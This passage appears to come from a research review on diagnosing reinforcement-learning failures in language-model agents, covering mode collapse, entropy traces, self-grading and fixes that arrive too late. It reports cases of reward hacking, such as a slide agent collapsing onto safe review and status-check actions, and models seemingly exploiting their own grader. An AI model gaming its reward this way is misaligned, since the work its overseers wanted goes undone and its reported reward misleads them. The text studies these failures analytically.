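A run that matches one of these rows may not have two separate faults. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe reward hacking that caused mode collapse onto a single action. The narrow policy earned more reward than the varied one, so successful optimization would produce the same narrowing. Forcing the agent to use more tools would have treated this symptom without fixing the reward.

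The label "exploit" can be wrong too. He et al. trained models on arithmetic puzzles and had them grade their own answers. Around step 200, the grades agreed less often with the truth. He et al. interpret this drop as an attempt to exploit the grader. Agreement then recovered, and the true score rose throughout. An engineer who stopped the run at step 200 could have wrongly reported that exploitation had taken over.

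Late checkpoints may no longer show what went wrong first. By the end of Wang's runs, predictions were perfect, so the prediction reward hardly varied between attempts. Entropy had recovered, and every attempt failed. Someone given only a final checkpoint might conclude that the tasks were too hard, although earlier checkpoints of the same run had solved some of them.

The date of a collapse, like the onset of hacking, depends on how it is defined. Wang's 4-billion-parameter agent began to decline around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. A change in another trace at step 60 would come after the collapse if we date the collapse to step 45, but before it if we date it to step 85.

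Gaps in evaluation and logging make this harder. The slide agent stopped finishing presentations between steps 200 and 300, but Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam ran no evaluations between those steps and report no entropy curve. Their causal explanation is convincing, but it rests on how the reward works rather than on timing. Wang evaluated every five steps but did not log how much of each group's spread came from the prediction reward, the one quantity that would have shown directly when that reward became dominant.

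Removing the original cause can come too late, as it did in Alam and Rastogi's scheduling experiment. Seventy steps after a collapsed agent's success first reached zero, Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The largest advantages fell from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, as intended, but success was still zero at all 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps, as the agent had no successes left to learn from. The same change had worked when Wang made it from the start. Phasing out the prediction reward before the decline also worked, with success ending at 40.1%.

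The code-reasoning study found that recovery varied. It took models trained on confidence rewards and gave them 40 steps of test-based rewards:

| Confidence reward used first | Restarted from step 50 | Restarted from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform distribution) | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |

Training on tests from the beginning gave 15.4%. The two models had similarly low entropy at step 105, about 0.14 and 0.13, so the entropy trace would not have shown which one could recover.

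In other cases the fix is incomplete. Without the 0.01 bonus in the slide task, a review would earn 0 and a failed tool call −1.0, so reviewing would still be the safe choice. A KL penalty would slow the drift toward reviewing but would not raise the reward for making slides. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam recommend penalizing status checks or giving a smaller reward for each repeat, which would change the reward itself, but they did not rerun the training to test this.
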